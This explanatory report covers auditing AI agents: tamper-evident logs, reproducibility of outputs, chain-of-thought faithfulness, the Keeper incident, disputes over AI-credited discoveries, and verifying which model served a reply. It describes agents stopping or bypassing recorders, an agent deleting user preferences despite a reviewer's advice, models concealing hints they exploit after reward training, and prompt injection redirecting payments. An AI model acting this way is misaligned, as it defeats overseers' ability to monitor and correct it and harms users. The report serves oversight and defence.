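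If the recorder runs under the same account as the agent on the same computer, the agent might be able to stop it, edit its files or copy its key, even if the recorder is a separate program. A recorder that only monitors the agent's traffic misses anything the agent sends by another route.

The firm can give the bank credential to the gateway instead of the agent, so that the agent can't pay anyone without going through the gateway. The gateway records each order before forwarding it. If the log is unavailable, the gateway should refuse to pay, since an attacker could otherwise disable the log and then send the money. The drawback is that a fault in the log will also stop genuine payments.

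None of this protects the log from whoever runs the gateway. An administrator who manages the agent, the gateway and the log can alter both the payment and the evidence of it. Sharif recommends keeping two copies of the log. The firm's staff can search one, while a compliance team or outside auditor controls the other, which accepts new entries but does not allow edits. Comparing the two hourly or daily would expose a change to the first.

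The log also needs protection from unauthorized readers. Bengio and colleagues note that Google treats agents' logs themselves as a potential target for attackers, because the logs may contain users' requests and sensitive details of tool calls.

### Two tested systems

Zhang built PunkGo, a recorder for agents that run on a person's own computer. An agent submits each action to a central program, which checks the agent's permissions and remaining action budget. If the action passes, the program adds it to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt. Only this program can write to the log, so two entries can't overwrite each other. The user can also require approval before certain actions, and the program records both the request and the answer.

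On a desktop computer, recording an action typically took 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the prototype handled about 400 actions per second. An inclusion proof for a log of 10,000 entries was 448 bytes and took 19 milliseconds to produce. The proof stays small as the log grows, but the prototype loads every hash to produce one, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries because it was too slow.

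Zhang also tested whether the system detected tampering. After recording five actions, Zhang edited the third one directly in the database. The edited entry no longer matched the hash in the tree, and its inclusion proof failed against the original root.

That result depends on someone still having the original root. Zhang states that a person with full control of the computer could stop the program, edit the database and rebuild the whole tree. To defend against this, the user would have to send roots to an outside party or run the program inside protected hardware, and the prototype does neither.

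PunkGo's log can also be inaccurate or incomplete. An agent runs commands itself and then reports the results. PunkGo checks that each report has the right format, but not that it is true. It doesn't confine the agent either, so an agent with another way to run commands could leave them unreported.

Zhang's program deliberately does not record the actions it refuses. In one test, it recorded all 15 permitted actions and none of the five forbidden ones. But a record of refusals would help an investigator, since repeated attempts to pay an unknown account, for example, could point to a prompt injection. Zhang suggests logging refusals as an option, and Sharif's format records them and has a field for the reasons.

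Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, tested a recorder that observes more of the agent's activity directly. It sits between the agent and its tools, passes on each request and receives the reply. It then sends hashes of both to a separate service, which signs a receipt with its own key. Other programs read the receipts and raise an alarm if the agent seems to be deviating from its instructions.

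Over 150 test runs, the system added less than 6.5 percent to running time. The receipts were good enough to reconstruct the full sequence of actions in 85 percent of runs, compared with about 74 percent for a simpler log monitor. These figures are rough, because the paper's text and tables disagree on other results, such as the false alarm rate.

Even if the results are accurate, an investigator could not fully reconstruct about one run in seven. The system also took about 12 seconds on average to detect a violation, long enough for an agent to send the 4,800 euros. Gupta's claim that an agent cannot act undetected is true only if the agent cannot reach its tools without going through the recorder.

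### Draft standards for agent logs

If the firm, the payment agent's developer and the bank keep logs in different formats, an auditor has to match them by hand. Several people have proposed common formats to the IETF, the body responsible for the Web Bot Auth standard for signed requests.

Sharif's draft, last revised in August 2026, specifies the fields of each entry and how to link entries in a hash chain. It requires software to put each entry into a standard form before hashing it, so that two programs get the same hash for the same entry even if they arrange its fields differently. The last entry in each session contains a count of the entries and a hash covering the session.

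Kühlewind and Birkholz are more concerned with connecting records across companies. Their draft proposes separate records for conversations with the user, actions, delegations and changes in permission. In one example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that they can't cancel. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's. Linked records would help the user find out which of the three agents made the mistake.

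Other drafts deal with narrower problems. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts an existing IETF design for transparency logs to agents' actions. In *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), the platform that issued an agent's identity signs the log entries, so the agent can't forge them. But this log covers only the creation, status changes and revocation of that identity, so it would not record the invoice payment.

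*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) describes a file that holds a hash-chained log, a signature and a small program for checking them. Including the program is convenient, but an auditor should check the log with their own software, because a dishonest firm could supply a program that always reports success.

All five are individual drafts, which anyone may submit. To become an IETF standard, a draft normally has to be adopted by a working group, revised and approved by the wider organisation. Until then, nobody has to follow the rules it marks "must" or "required". Sharif's statement that the format addresses the record-keeping rules in the EU's AI Act is Sharif's own interpretation, not a regulator's, so it isn't binding either. The IETF's page for Sharif's first version lists no formal standing within the organisation, and under the draft's terms, it should be cited only as "work in progress".

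Drafts also expire after six months unless someone replaces them. The versions by Stone, Emirdag and Hood were due to expire in September, October and November 2026.

In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF to hold a session on forming a working group for agent audit records (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The IETF declined on 6 July. That does not rule out a later request, and Kühlewind and Birkholz published a revised draft in September. A firm that adopts one of these formats now may have to change it later.

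### How long to keep the log

A log is useful only if it still exists when someone discovers the problem. In the invoice example, discovery took a month. OpenAI's attack on RubyGems went unattributed for four months, so an investigator with only 90 days of records would have found no trace of it.

Sharif recommends keeping entries for at least 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others, counted from the end of the session. The longer period exceeds the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act and is meant to allow time for audits and investigations. Storage is not much of an obstacle, since Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 entries a day would fill 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes in a year, before compression.

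That estimate doesn't include the original invoices, prompts and replies, which a firm may delete sooner. Once they are gone, no one can use the hashes in the log to verify them. The firm also needs to keep the public keys for verifying its old signatures.

Some of the evidence may exist only at the company that provides the model. OpenAI confirmed the RubyGems attack after reviewing its agents' activity, so at least some records of its own research had survived for those four months. OpenAI or any other provider may keep a customer's requests for a different length of time, which the firm has to check in its contract. The firm is safer saving its own copy of each request and reply when the agent makes the payment.

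When the firm deletes old entries, it can keep the hash of the last one it removes and use that as the new start of the chain, so the remaining entries still pass their checks. If it has to erase a single entry from the middle, for example under privacy law, Sharif's format replaces the entry with a marker that preserves the original hash. An auditor can then verify the entries on either side, but has to rely on the firm's explanation of why it removed the one between them.

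## Does a complete record show why an AI system decided as it did?

Suppose the firm's log is complete and nobody has altered it. It shows that the agent opened the invoice, looked up the supplier file, received two different account numbers, and sent the 4,800 euros to the one on the invoice. The firm knows what the agent did, but not why it chose the account number on the invoice or whether it would do so again.

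If engineers rerun the same model on the same inputs and it again picks the wrong account for a payment, they can study the fault, but the rerun doesn't explain it. An explanation has to identify what led the model to pick that account, such as a line on the invoice announcing new bank details.

In November 2026, the matchmaking company Keeper had a detailed record of what an AI system did but still could not determine why. Jake Kozloski, who runs the company, published a timeline from the work logs of Claude, which had helped write Keeper's code. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), an engineer had told Claude to test every preference that members had stated about looks, including skin tone. A helper agent labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside, and another added skin tone. A later agent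 deleted those preferences, although a reviewing agent had advised leaving the decision to a person. By Keeper's count, about 6.5 percent of members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

Kozloski concluded that Claude had imposed an ideology on his product, while Anthropic denies that Claude secretly sabotages code. The log is consistent with Kozloski's conclusion, but also with an agent that misapplied a rule about discrimination. The same code discarded preferences about freckles because Keeper's model did not track them. Kozloski had also asked a rival model, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, and then relied on it to summarize the timeline.

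### Why a rerun can give a different answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random, favouring high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

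In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested whether a model gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. It used Qwen3-235B, which anyone can download, and asked it for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. *The Unseen Variable* reports that the runs produced 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

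Rounding is part of the cause. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

The order changes because a server processes several users' requests in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the chip splits up its sums. Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025), identifies varying server load as the main reason answers differ. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a small rounding difference can determine which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.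 Our agent's choice of account could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at 10:02.

After Thinking Machines rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that this fix added about 61.5 percent overhead, which the team behind SGLang, a program for running models, later cut to about 34 percent.

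Later work has tried to reduce the slowdown from making answers repeatable. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for a repeatable answer could cut a server's output by 56 percent, because every other request in the batch had to use the slower routines too. It instead generates text with the fast routines, checks it, and redoes any part that fails, so the slowdown depends on how much of the traffic needs repeatable answers. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the fast routines and pads batches to a fixed shape. *Vosti* (2026) points out that fixed routines are not enough if the server divides up a long prompt differently or reuses stored work from an earlier request, so the whole serving system has to be repeatable.

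Repeatable answers are therefore possible with extra engineering, but *LLM-42* notes that they are used mainly for debugging and verification. A firm that rents a model from a provider usually can't arrange them after the fact. If it uses random sampling, it also needs the starting number of the random generator. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) stresses that the sampling and rounding problems must be fixed separately, because fixing one doesn't fix the other.

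Agents are harder to rerun because the supplier file may have changed since the payment, so the engineers have to give the model the tool results saved in the log instead of calling the tools again. Even then, a rerun that picks a different account doesn't prove that someone tampered with the log. A matching rerun does support the log, provided the provider ran the same model, which the next section covers.

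Reruns are more useful for finding causes when the engineers change the input. They could run the case 100 times with the line about new bank details and 100 times without it. If the agent paid the account on the invoice 97 times with the line and twice without it, they would have strong evidence that the line influenced the decision. One run of each would prove little, since the decision might have changed anyway.

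### Whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or reasoning trace. In our case it might read: "The invoice is newer than the supplier file, so I will use the account number on the invoice." The trace may not explain the decision to the investigator, because it is more text from the same model, and the model may have reached its answer in another way.

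*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines a trace as faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers look for indirect signs. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues planted superficial cues in prompts and found that models followed the cues but gave other reasons for their answers. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes into them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still reach the correct answer, which suggests that the answer did not always depend on the written steps.

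Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to a particular answer. The six types of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and a note that the answer came from unauthorized access to the system. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was probably the cause, and the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. They also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

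Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. In a related experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks where following a wrong hint earned a reward. The model learned to exploit the hints in more than 99 percent of cases, but in five of the six set-ups it mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

Both models are now old, and hints are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* used no hints. One sign of unfaithfulness was a model giving the same answer to "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", with a different justification each time. Reasoning models showed such signs less often than other models, but they were still not entirely faithful.

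Research in 2026 has distinguished faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a reader of the trace can detect what matters. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out a key factor, and that monitorability varies sharply between model families. It also cites a finding that the reasoning text may be more faithful than the answer the user sees, a gap that *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines in models with downloadable weights. An auditor should therefore ask for the full trace, because the explanation at the end of a reply and a provider's summary of the reasoning are poorer substitutes.

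Some researchers translate a model's internal activity into text instead of reading its trace. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues copied the numbers inside a model as it worked and trained a second model to answer ordinary questions about them. The second model could recover facts that the first had learned in training but that were not in its prompt. Such a tool might show that our agent's model had detected the mismatch between the two account numbers without writing it down.

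The translation can be wrong, though, because the second model's output may be a guess. Even an accurate translation shows only that the information was present. To test whether it affected the payment, the investigator would have to alter the internal activity and see whether the payment changed. With a closed model, only the provider, or someone it gives access to, can translate or alter that activity.

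METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defends the use of traces in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). A model can follow a simple hint without mentioning it. When METR made the hints hard enough that the model had to work through them step by step, the steps nearly always appeared in the trace. On this view, a trace is more reliable for detecting complicated schemes, which are often what investigators fear most, than for detecting the influence of small nudges.

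An incomplete trace can also help engineers choose what to test. If the new bank details appear in our agent's trace, the engineers know which line to delete in their reruns. They can't rule out that the details affected the decision just because the trace omits them.

This evidence could get worse if developers train models in ways that make their reasoning harder to read. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired published a letter urging the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information, but agreed that the whole industry needs to commit to keeping models monitorable, according to Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

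### What a lender or employer has to explain

People in the European Union have a right to know why software turned them down for a loan. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts the leading case, in which an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month, even though her credit score was good. The company relied on an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

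On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on what the agency had to tell her under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), whoever is responsible for the decision must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data the system used, and how. The court suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it.

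A company can't refuse outright by calling the method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

A lender might comply by telling an applicant that it used their income, their debts and two missed payments, and that it would have approved the loan without the missed payments. The right also applies when an employer's software rejects job applicants without real human involvement. The employer might say that the software compared the CV with five listed requirements and found no forklift licence.

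A lender that uses a simple scoring formula can calculate such statements. If it uses a language model, asking the model for its reasons and passing them on is risky, because the hint experiments show that the stated reasons may not be the principles actually applied. It is safer to run the application many times with the missed payments and many times without them. If removing them rarely changes the result, the lender should not give them as the reason.

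### Testing many decisions for bias

Explanations of single decisions are especially weak at exposing discrimination, because a biased system can produce a respectable reason for each refusal. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name, which is German in one and Turkish in the other. In 900 pairs, both applications get the same result. In the other 100, the system approves only the application with the German name 75 times and only the one with the Turkish name 25 times.

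If the name made no difference, each of those 100 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 75 to 25 would occur less than once in a million tests. The auditor can conclude that the name affects decisions without reading any explanations.

The test still can't show that the name caused a particular applicant's refusal. If random variation accounts for about 25 pairs in each direction, a third of the 75 refusals would have happened anyway. For the same reason, a rejected applicant who sees only their own file has almost no chance of proving bias.

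Karvonen and Marks found this pattern in a hiring test, reported in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They gave language models CVs that differed only in signs of race and gender, along with realistic details about the employer. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percent, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' reasoning traces contained no sign that race or gender had played a part.

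Paired tests have limits too. Invented applications may not resemble real ones, and bias can enter through details other than names, such as a postcode. An auditor who studies past decisions avoids the first problem but has to separate bias from real differences between applicants. Either way, the auditor needs access to the system or to many of its decisions, and the lender or employer controls both.

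### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Two disputes in September 2026 were about what led to a discovery. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed grow without limit in a finite time. A computer has checked the proof, but that check establishes only that the mathematics is right, not where the ideas came from.

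Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but collaborated privately, had just solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. They had also used a smooth outside force, an approach Buckmaster says almost nobody else was pursuing. Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. On a call with OpenAI, he asked whether its model had trained on those sessions and, by his account, got no answer. "I do not know whether our data was used," he wrote in a statement quoted by Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, adding that he was accusing no one. He has called for an independent investigation.

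OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that the company started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that two famous problems had been solved, and realized only later that the rumours concerned this pair. It gave separate groups of agents every official version of the problem, with and without an outside force. According to OpenAI, neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and its own Euler result uses no outside force. But it wrote that it "cannot rule out" that data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. This data was de-identified, which removes personal details but may leave the mathematics.

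The next day OpenAI went further, saying it was impossible for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system "in any way, including training", as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports. Those two months include the pair's August breakthrough, so the denial covers the most important period. It doesn't cover Buckmaster's earlier prompts or any that Alpöge wrote.

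Another mathematician, Andreas Thom, has asked whether private ChatGPT conversations informed an earlier OpenAI result. According to The Indian Express' *Navier-Stokes problem*, an OpenAI researcher replied, "that did not happen", but Thom objects that this did not settle whether the conversations were used in training. Thom had switched off the training setting in June, but Notebookcheck points out that users can't verify that the setting works.

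### Anthropic's enzyme finding

On 23 September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. It said its scientists had given "only high-level direction". NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme itself, but claimed that the pattern of repeating DNA beside it was new.

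Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist formerly at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same system for years and had identified the repeats more than a year earlier. He had shared drafts of a dissertation and a manuscript with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports that journalists reviewed Mestre's messages and other materials. These seemed to show that Claude was extensively involved in the research, but could not show what Anthropic did with the information.

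Mestre does not allege deliberate copying. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says it is more plausible that people with prior knowledge steered the search more than Anthropic's announcement suggested. That knowledge could have come from somewhere other than his chats. A bioengineer in California said many people in the field knew about these systems, and a company included the enzymes in a 2023 patent filing.

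### Records that could settle the disputes

The unpublished work could have reached either result in several ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Possible route | Records that would test it | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Staff heard about the idea and passed it on to the agents | Every prompt, and staff messages from before and during the work | The AI company |
| The agents found the drafts while working | Logs of the agents' tool calls, and a copy of the material they could search | The AI company |
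| The model learned from the drafts in training | The training data, and the account's settings at the time | The AI company; the researchers hold the drafts to compare |
| Both sides built on the same earlier work | Papers and patents, and logs showing which ones the agents read | The public; the AI company holds the logs |

The researchers can prove what they typed and when, but the companies hold nearly all the other evidence. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts, which would help with the first route if the set was complete. Anthropic has not published the exact prompts for its enzyme search, but it has disclosed that it gave Claude five examples of similar enzymes. An outside biologist who saw those examples could judge how strongly they pointed towards the system that Mestre had studied.

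An independent examiner could search the training data for distinctive formulas or gene sequences from the drafts. Removing names from the drafts would not hide these, but rewriting the text might. A match would prove that the model had trained on the work, but not that it had needed the work to succeed. To test that, the company would have to retrain the model without the drafts and repeat the model's search for a result many times. For OpenAI's proof, that would mean repeating an effort that cost millions of dollars.

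Researchers may also struggle to force the companies to cooperate. *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* (Im, 2026) finds that current law offers researchers few firm remedies. Copyright doesn't protect ideas or methods, and a court might decide that a researcher who typed a secret into a chatbot had given up its secrecy.

An advisory panel on mathematics and AI has urged companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power used for future results. When OpenAI released 722 more mathematical manuscripts in October, it included summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of computing power and the number of problems attempted, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Those disclosures help outsiders judge how much the model did by itself, but they can't show whose unpublished work was in its training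 data.

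## Can a provider prove which model produced an output?

The firm's log contains the name of the model version that chose the wrong account number, but the firm usually has no evidence for that name beyond the provider's claim, because it only sent text to a web address and received text back. If the provider had run a smaller model instead at 10:02, the log would contain the same line, and engineers who later reran the payment on the advertised model would be studying the wrong system.

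### Model substitution

Large models are expensive to run, so a provider can save money by serving a cheaper model under the same name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution. A provider might replace the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with the 70-billion-parameter version, or use a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits and loses some precision. It may also reroute requests to another model because the requested one is overloaded. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds savings that are harder to notice, such as skipping some of the model's layers, dropping the start of a long conversation, or returning a stored answer to a similar question.

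Sometimes the provider doesn't know either. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks stopped its models from choosing the most likely next tokens. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back.

The risk is greater with resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models without revealing how they obtain it. Researchers had used them in 187 academic papers. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through Google's own service and about 37 percent through the three resellers tested.

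Substitution also undermines safety testing, because an evaluation of one version is no evidence about another. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants were particularly interested in proving which version is running, so that an auditor can tell whether it is the one that outsiders evaluated. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card, the developer's published description of a model, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

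### Comparing a service's answers with a reference

An auditor who can only send prompts can still compare the replies with those of a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as the standard statistical problem of deciding whether two sets of samples come from the same source.

1. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model.
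2. For each pair of replies to a prompt, software measures the similarity *k*, for example the share of positions at which both have the same character.
3. It computes *D* = (average *k* within the reference replies) + (average *k* within the service's replies) − 2 × (average *k* between the two sets).
4. It shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and counts how often chance alone produces a *D* as large.

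If the reference replies match each other at 60 percent of positions, the service's replies match each other at 62 percent, and replies from different sets match at 50 percent, then *D* = 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.22. If the models were identical, *D* would be close to zero. In 2024 the test detected differences from Meta's released weights in 11 of 31 services offering Llama models.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one reply per prompt from the service. The auditor draws about 100 replies from a local copy of the model and ranks the service's reply among them by how likely the copy was to produce it. If the service runs the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. The paper reports results for quantized, fine-tuned and completely replaced models.

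Zhang and colleagues instead used fingerprinting, sending prompts chosen to make different models answer differently. Of 24 model offerings from the three resellers, 11 failed the check and another three gave answers unusually far from the official model's. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with a specific other model as evidence of substitution, but not proof. They consider a poor exam score weaker evidence, because an unstable service could also cause it.

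These tests cost little and need no cooperation from the provider. But a dishonest provider can recognise test prompts and answer them with the real model, or send a random share of all requests to a cheaper one. If that share is one in 20, only about five of an auditor's 100 prompts will go to the cheaper model. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that a company could alter replies for a single demographic group or even one person, in which case an auditor with an ordinary account might never receive an altered reply.

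The auditor also needs a trustworthy reference. For a closed model, the reference is usually the developer's own service, so the test can expose a reseller that substitutes another model but not a developer that has changed its model for everyone. A pass applies only to the service at the time of the test, so it would be weak evidence about which model handled the 4,800-euro payment.

### Recomputing the answer

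A verifier with a copy of the weights can check a reply by running the model again. Rounding and server load can change the result, so the verifier has to allow for small differences. Token-DiFR, a method by Karvonen and colleagues, performs this check in four steps.

1. The provider and the verifier agree on the model, its settings and the starting number for the random generator.
2. The provider generates the reply as usual and keeps the text.
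3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the whole reply into its own copy. At each position, it computes which token it would have chosen, and by how much it preferred that token to the provider's.
4. It averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the gaps between honest machines.

The random generator adds a little noise to each token's score, and the model picks the token with the highest total. Because the provider and the verifier use the same starting number, they add the same noise. Suppose the verifier's copy gives the digit 4 a total of 12.3 and the digit 7 a total of 12.1, and the provider's reply contains a 7. Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.2. If the gap were 6, the provider probably ran something else.

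In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The method could distinguish a model quantized to four bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Small changes in the settings were harder to detect when the provider and the verifier used different chips. The transfer order in our example might be only a few dozen tokens long, so the firm would do better to check a day's replies together.

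The provider does no extra work. The verifier needs suitable hardware, but checking a finished reply is often three to five times faster than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens at once. Anyone can already test a service that offers an open model by requesting replies at temperature zero, which removes the need for a shared random seed.

Other methods compare the model's internal activity. In TOPLOC, the provider sends a compact record of the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, and the verifier recomputes them. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's threshold missed small deviations such as quantization. Their own version, Activation-DiFR, detected four-bit quantization from two tokens. Both methods show that the claimed model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. A provider could write the reply with a cheaper model, or by hand, then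 run the claimed model over the finished text and send the correct internal values.

For a closed model, the verifier must be the provider or someone it trusts with the weights, so the customer has to take the verifier's word. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a way for customers to check part of the calculation themselves. The provider commits to the weights and every intermediate result by publishing the roots of Merkle trees, which are also used to protect logs. It then reveals the values along a randomly chosen path through the model, and the customer checks that part. Committing to the results took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4. But the check would often miss changes to only a few steps, and each check reveals some of the weights.

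### Hardware attestation

With attestation, a chip signs a statement about which software is running. To cover a model's reply, the procedure could work as follows.

1. The chip's manufacturer places a secret key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the server starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it, and a security chip stores the hashes. The last piece hashes the model's weights as it loads them.
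3. The customer sends a random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old report.
4. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the random number and a new public key that the server's software has just created.
5. The customer checks the manufacturer's certificate and the signature, and compares the hashes with the published ones for the approved software and model.
6. The server's software signs each reply with its new secret key, which ties the reply to the server in the report.

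Companies mainly use this technology to keep secrets. Anthropic describes "Confidential Inference" as a way to protect model weights from theft and to show that customers' data is readable only on servers that can be verified as trustworthy. According to noze's company blog post *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Anthropic and Pattern Labs published a scheme in June 2025 in which a key server releases decryption keys only if the measured software matches the expected software. They called it a sketch of early research.

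The model runs in its ordinary form, and the added time comes mostly from encrypting data on its way to and from the chip, so attestation adds far less time than the cryptographic proofs described below. But the customer has to trust the manufacturer's keys and internal software, and whoever inspected the server's programs and published their hashes. A hash taken at startup will not change if an intruder later exploits a flaw in the approved software.

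Physical access is a particular problem. noze quotes NVIDIA's documentation for its H100 chip, which excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection. A company guarding its rented server's data against remote intruders may accept that exclusion, but it matters more to a customer who suspects the provider, because the provider may have the chip in its own building. Song adds that the method ties customers to certain chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

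### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone performed a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it, so a customer can check the provider's calculation without having the model's weights or trusting the chip that ran it.

Most of a language model's work is multiplying grids of numbers, and checking a multiplication is much easier than doing it. Suppose the provider multiplies grid *A*, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by grid *B*, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). It reports the result *C*, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The customer picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, and uses them to combine the columns of *B*:

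5 × 1 + 6 × 10 = 65, and 7 × 1 + 8 × 10 = 87.

Applying *A* to these two numbers gives

1 × 65 + 2 × 87 = 239, and 3 × 65 + 4 × 87 = 543.

Combining the columns of *C* in the same way gives 19 + 220 = 239 and 43 + 500 = 543, so the result passes. For grids with 5,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes 125 billion small multiplications, while this check takes 75 million.

The provider must not know the random numbers in advance. If it knew they would be 1 and 10, it could report a false first row of (29, 21), which also gives 239. With 1 and 11, the false row would give 260 instead of the correct 261. Proof systems therefore make the provider commit to its results before it learns the random numbers.

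This simple check still requires the customer to have both grids. More elaborate versions remove that need.

1. The provider rewrites the model in whole-number arithmetic, which avoids rounding differences, and publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. It runs the request and commits to every intermediate result.
3. Software hashes these commitments to generate the random numbers, so the provider can't choose them.
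4. The provider computes a short proof that the committed results pass the checks. It adds random values that hide the weights.
5. The customer checks the proof against the prompt, the reply and the published commitment.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that does this for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. The model uses only about 17 billion parameters for each token, which keeps the proof manageable. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 20 seconds.

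*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that proving which model produced an output takes 70 to 95 times as much computing time as running the model with vLLM, a common program for running models. FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second when it proves 24 requests together, but only 17 when it proves one at a time.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves longer replies from smaller models. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents at public prices. A firm might pay that to document a 4,800-euro transfer, though probably not for every message its agents exchange. Older systems were slow even on much shorter outputs. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports taking almost nine minutes on an ordinary processor to prove 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that another system,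 VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Maverick.

| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time | Ordinary running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 803 seconds | Not given |
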